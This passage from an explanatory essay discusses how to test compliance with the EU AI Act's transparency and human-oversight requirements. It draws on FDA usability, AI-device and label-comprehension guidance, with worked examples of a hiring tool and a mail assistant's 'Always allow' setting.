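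People may also disagree about the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats an impact ratio (one of the measures in the FairAware dashboard) below 0.80 as unfair. Selecting three of ten women and four of ten men gives 0.75. An overseer might still consider the process fair, since selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1.00, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics than the provider does. An evaluator can avoid this by planting errors nobody would dispute, such as the rejection of an applicant for lacking a qualification that is on their CV.

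Responsibility is also divided between the provider, which designs the screen, and the employer, which decides how many applications each overseer handles in a day. Both the design and the workload can cause over-reliance. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly extends to making them aware of automation bias. If so, a provider's test in a quiet room would be only part of the evidence, because a tired overseer with a long queue may behave differently.

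Providers could also overreact by designing systems that make overseers doubt every decision, so a test of Article 14 has to count the good decisions that overseers overturn as well as the bad ones they miss.

A decision can already count as automated under EU data protection law even if a person has a formal role in it. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final loan decision rested decisively on an automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under data protection law.

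### How the FDA validates medical devices

The FDA's approach starts with what people do. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, describes a test that companies run near the end of development. Companies can use another method if it satisfies the law. The recommended procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The company identifies the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm, including harm from compromised care.
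2. It recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of intended users, such as nurses and patients. Its own employees don't count as representative users.
3. Participants get the training that real users would get, and some time passes before the test.
4. They use the final design in realistic simulated conditions while observers record mistakes, near misses and difficulties.
5. The company asks questions about essential knowledge that observers can't see in use, such as who should avoid the device.
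6. It interviews participants about what went wrong, works out the causes and decides whether to change the design. If it makes a change to reduce a serious risk, it tests again.

The FDA would rarely count a lost tax letter as serious harm, but its method suits the mail assistant well. Granting and withdrawing "Always allow" would both be critical tasks. Owners would clear a realistic backlog of mail without knowing that the test was about the "Always allow" button, and then answer a question such as "Which mail can it delete now?" If an owner wrongly answered "only junk", the company would have to find out why, even if that owner had pressed nothing dangerous.

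The guidance sets no percentage that participants must get right. The company judges each mistake by its cause and the harm it could do, which makes sense with so few participants.

As with groups of inspectors, the test is more likely to catch common problems than rare ones. A mistake that one user in five would make has a 96% chance of appearing among 15 participants, but one that only one user in twenty would make has a 54% chance. If all 15 participants succeed, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, using a one-sided 95% limit, so the test can't certify that rare problems are absent.

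### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It links transparency to usability because the people who need important information must be able to get it and understand it. The draft recommends that labelling explain how the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, its performance and its known limitations. It also treats usability evaluation as a way to check that users can find and understand such information.

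The draft's approach combines the information Article 13 requires with a way to find out whether readers understand it. A radiologist might have a page of accurate performance figures and still not realise that the device performs worse on scans from older machines. The draft would give the company reason to test whether radiologists notice that limitation and take it into account.

The FDA issued the document as a draft for comment, not for implementation, so it supports a legal argument less strongly than final guidance would. A company preparing a submission should check whether the agency has since replaced it. Under either version, changing the model could make an old validation result irrelevant.

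### Setting a pass mark in advance

Nonprescription medicines offer a precedent for a numerical standard of comprehension. Buyers may have only the label, so a company may have to show that ordinary people understand it. The FDA's 2010 guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, recommends deciding beforehand which messages matter most and what level of comprehension each should reach. A warning that prevents serious harm needs a higher target than advice on storage. Participants read the label and use it to answer questions about specific situations, such as whether someone with a certain illness should take the medicine. The studies should include people with low literacy.

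A common rule is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach the target, so a good result from a small group isn't enough. With *p* for the share of right answers, *n* for the number of people and *z* = 1.96, one standard formula, known as Wilson's, is:

Lower limit = (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose the mail assistant's team decides that 90% of owners must know that "Always allow" covers the archive. The table shows two possible results.

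| Owners tested | Right answers | Share right | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 93% | 86.3% | Fails |
| 400 | 372 | 93% | 90.1% | Passes |

If a team doesn't set a target before a study, it could get a result of 78% and then decide that 75% was enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn of a similar problem with audits of human oversight, where a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. This is much harder if the company has written down and justified a target before the study.

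Choosing the target is still a judgement. A 90% target allows up to one owner in ten to be mistaken, which may be tolerable when a deletion can be undone and far too many when it is permanent. A company can also make the questions too easy, so a regulator should review them along with the target. People who understand a label may still ignore it, so the FDA distinguishes comprehension studies from studies of whether people correctly judge if a medicine suits them and studies of how they use it at home.

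### Cost and certainty against validity

Documents are cheap to check as proof, and a company can know before launch whether it has what the regulator wants. Langer and colleagues give examples of checklist items for Article 14, such as whether overseers have received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Small companies without a compliance department benefit most from that clarity, because uncertainty about the law could discourage them from using AI at all. Tests, by contrast, need experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat tests after updates or staff changes.

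A company can meet every formal requirement while its overseers understand very little, since a training certificate shows only that someone attended. To test whether the training worked, Langer and colleagues suggest having overseers monitor a system for a set time and recording whether they detect errors, step in when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. This measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve much more directly than a certificate does.

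One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money but could miss the worst cases. The answer to "Has the overseer received training?" may be a clear yes even if the overseer misunderstood all of the training. It would be better to decide when to test based on the potential harm, as the FDA does with critical tasks.

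For the hiring tool, a regulator could accept documents as proof that the provider supplies the information Article 13 lists, but require a test of how overseers handle decisions that could wrongly exclude someone. Overseers would review a realistic batch of applications with planted errors, at the pace their employer expects. The provider would set acceptable rates of missed errors and mistaken overrides beforehand. It would need to repeat the test when a new model changes the tool's decisions, but not each time it corrects the manual.
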